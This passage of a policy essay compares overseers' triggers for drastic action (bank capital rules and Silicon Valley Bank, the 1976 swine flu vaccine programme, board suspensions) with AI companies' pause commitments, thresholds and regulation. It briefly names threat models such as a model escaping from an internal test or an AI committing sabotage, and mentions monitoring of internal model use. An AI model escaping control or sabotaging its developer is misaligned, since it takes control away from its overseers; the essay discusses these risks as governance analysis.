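The financial crisis of 2008 was the law's first severe test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that regulators' use of the law had grown tenfold. But among the banks that went through the process because their capital had fallen, every one that failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

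The GAO explained that a bank's management and the quality of its loans usually deteriorate first, and its capital drops only when it records the losses. Regulators had often spotted these problems long before a bank failed and had the power to act, but did not do so consistently. The GAO recommended adding triggers based on signs of trouble other than falling capital.

The law may still have been useful despite these results. Regulators told the GAO that it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. A comparison of failed banks leaves out those that raised capital and survived, so it misses one of the law's main benefits.

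Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 without reaching any of the law's triggers. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported about $16 billion of equity and a main capital ratio of about 12 percent. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its long-term bonds by about $15 billion, but accounting rules let a bank leave out such losses on bonds it intends to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses leaves about $1 billion of equity against $212 billion of assets, or 0.5 percent, far below the level that requires closure.

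On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. A 90-day deadline is of little use when a run takes two days.

A trigger based on market values would have given earlier warning, but also false alarms. American banks together had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on bonds at the end of 2022, and most of the banks survived. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because over 90 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money. A better trigger would have combined unrealised losses with the share of deposits above the insured limit.

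Discretion failed at SVB too. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses but were slow to move from criticism to enforcement, partly because they felt pressure to collect more evidence first.

Officials then used another escape clause. The 1991 law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which can leave large depositors with losses. An exception for threats to the whole financial system requires two-thirds majorities on the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, plus the treasury secretary's approval. Officials approved the exception within days of the failure and protected every depositor at the bank. The clause let them respond to a case the rule handled badly, but large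 depositors at other banks may now expect the same rescue, much like the people on the flood plain.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

An overseer can sometimes use a power in steps rather than all at once. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine influenza. Several others on the base had caught it, and scientists feared it was related to the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States and asked Congress for $135 million.

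Manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine in chicken eggs, so the government had to order it that spring to have it by autumn. It could decide later whether to inject people with it. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study written for the government, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg argued that officials had therefore decided more than they needed to, and that they had not said what evidence would make them reconsider.

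Evidence did arrive, as the southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu epidemic and nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and supported Ford's announcement, came to prefer stockpiling the swine flu vaccine. The programme continued, and vaccinations began on 1 October, by which time cancelling it would have meant reversing a presidential promise.

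The government suspended vaccinations on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received them, because of reports that some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. That harm would have been small compared with the benefit of stopping a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred.

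The argument for vaccinating at once was speed. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work. At the programme's actual pace of about 4 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken nearly a year, so stored vaccine might have reached most people too late.

The running example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an overseer can divide a power that costs 10 into a preparatory step that costs 2 and a final step that costs 8. The overseer prepares now, learns whether the danger is real, and takes the final step only if it is. If x is the chance that the final step comes too late, this is worth

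0.2 × (1 − x) × (100 − 8) − 2 = 16.4 − 18.4x

Doing everything now is worth 10, so dividing the power is better if x is below about 35 percent. In 1976, officials could have lowered x by preparing clinics and choosing in advance which signs of spread would start the injections. That trigger for the second step would have made it safer to take only the first step.

When a different swine flu appeared in 2009, American officials did separate the two decisions, ordering vaccine before deciding whether to use it. The virus caused a pandemic and they went ahead with vaccination, but much of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked. Separating the decisions helped officials avoid a premature commitment, but it could not speed up production.

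### Suspension, limited release and confidential reports

A board that suspects its chief executive can suspend them while it investigates. It can then reinstate them with less damage than after a dismissal if the suspicion is wrong, or show its findings to staff and investors if it is right. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without a full inquiry or a detailed explanation, and a suspension could have given them time for both.

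But a suspension also warns the chief executive. In the formula above, x becomes the chance that a dangerous executive regains control before the board can dismiss them. Altman's supporters reversed his dismissal in four days, and they might have reversed a suspension just as quickly. Suspending first suits a board with a secure majority and a successor whom staff will accept, but a board with a narrow majority may lose its chance to dismiss the executive.

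AI companies can divide a halt more easily. They can delay a general release, limit a model to vetted customers, restrict its use by their own staff, or switch it off. Anthropic has used two of these steps, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It paused the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

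Each step addresses only some dangers. Restricting customers reduces the chance that criminals will misuse a model, but does nothing about a model that escapes from a test inside the company. The company also has to keep the later steps possible, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

An insider can likewise report to a regulator first and keep public disclosure in reserve. Disclosure remains an option only if the insider has kept the evidence and leaves enough time for disclosure to work. An insider who expects the employer to discover the report and remove their access should collect the evidence they can lawfully keep before reporting.

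Having more steps can also make delay easier. SVB's supervisors had many steps between a private criticism and a closure, and they stayed too long on the early ones. An overseer can guard against this by setting a date when the next step will be taken unless someone decides against it and explains why in writing.

### What an AI trigger should measure

Banks at least have an agreed measure of capital. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in late 2024 what could serve a similar purpose for AI. The survey, by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, put 98 statements to 166 people. It distinguished four kinds of threshold:

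- Training compute: the amount of computation used to train a model.
- Capability: what a model can do, taken together with the safeguards around it.
- Red lines: abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- Risk: the probability and severity of harm.

Compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, but companies can design around a compute limit, and compute predicts danger poorly. Most participants agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too risky. Risk is closest to what matters, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The choice is similar to the one between a bank's reported capital, which is easy to read but out of date, and its true condition, which is hard to see.

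Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should announce when they cross one. They also warned that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on what a company should do after crossing one. Some participants doubted that thresholds are desirable, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied they are by asking which ones to use.

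The coordinated pausing scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. Whether developers must pause depends on the version of the scheme. Public pressure is the only sanction in the voluntary version, while the others rely on an agreement, a contract with a shared auditor, or the law. Alaga and Schuett would have each pause also cover similar models already in use and the publication of related research.

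An agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, which is one reason to give the auditor or the state a role. Alaga and Schuett also advise developers to plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising release dates. These preparations make a trigger less disruptive to obey, so developers are less tempted to ignore it.

### What became of the companies' promises

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. The original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

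Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in February 2026, as part of an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the withdrawal on the grounds that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

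People disagree about how firm the promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. A critic quoted in the discussion of the post replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

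Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, and a calculation of the global risk from a one-sided slowdown can support it. But Kydland and Prescott's theory also predicts that a company will find good reasons to drop a burdensome promise as the time to keep it nears. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, because both lead to the same revision.

The current policy sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage, and automated research. A model crosses the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the safety case is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also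 approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create similar risks anyway.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

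The thresholds have also moved. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an early threshold for autonomous abilities as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it applied that standard to a new model. In July 2026 it specified that steady progress would not cross the threshold for automated research, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time, and some may be sound. But it writes the thresholds it has to obey, like a bank setting its own capital requirement.

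OpenAI's framework has a different weakness. Its trigger for a pause has little force if only OpenAI can say whether it has been met. The company has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, might have crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. It deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the break-in, which was a smaller step than a pause.

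A company can also pause without a trigger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident had prompted the decision and the company's shares rose about 7 percent when trading began. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors do not always react badly to a short delay.

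Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. A waiting period is simple to check because it depends on a date rather than a judgement of danger, though someone still has to decide which models are powerful enough to count. The effect may be modest, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

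### Who else could decide

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI companies that they cannot slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Notebookcheck, two nonprofits organised it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later supported it as companies.

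The statement's signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development later, so its main benefit would be option value. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, contains no threshold, and does not say who should decide.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to make the idea more specific. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to draft thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. Crossing one would trigger "consideration" of moving staff and computers to safety research, protective measures and services for customers. IFP does not want the government or companies to commit yet, and sees planning together as the main benefit. This approach avoids binding anyone to a badly chosen threshold, but leaves the decision exposed to the pressures a trigger is meant to guard against.

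Amodei would go further and use legislation to limit the speed of development, though he told readers of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Johnson reports that he prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, and suggests that a federal AI centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

The companies' proposals for testing models before release differ in what happens by default. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under OpenAI's plan the federal evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI's deadline would allow a release if the evaluator was slow, whereas the deadline for failing banks is meant to close the bank even if the regulator is slow.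 Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, although both a test and a trigger would need one.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not fill this gap. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

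The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission and manage that risk. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

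The compute threshold triggers duties for the developer, not a halt. The Commission decides whether to order a halt, and the developer must comply if it does. The Commission can also start with a request for information or a safety measure and keep withdrawal in reserve. But withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop its developer from using it for research in California.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who decides | Is action compulsory? |
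|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or the state | Only in the versions based on contracts or law |
| Anthropic's policy | Capabilities, and rivals' progress and safety | Its executives, sometimes with the board and trust | By its own promise, in two situations |
| OpenAI's framework | Capabilities, in tiers | OpenAI | By its own promise, at the "critical" tier |
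| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No |
| IFP's guidelines | Risk from automated AI research | CAISI would draft the thresholds | No, only "consideration" |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, then the Commission's evaluation | The Commission | The Commission may act, and developers must then obey |

Unlike the bank law, none of these combines a number outsiders can check with a deadline for stopping. Copying that law too closely would be a mistake while the available numbers are such poor measures of danger, because a company could stay below a compute limit and still build something dangerous. Setting a deadline for a smaller step, such as an independent investigation within two weeks of a serious incident, would require less certainty than setting one for a halt.

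It would also help to make triggers harder to loosen than to tighten. Anthropic's policy allows a change to take effect on the day the company publishes it. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be too long for a technology that changes this quickly, but a company could apply stricter thresholds immediately and delay weaker ones by six months. Staff, trustees and regulators would then have time to object before a weaker threshold took effect.
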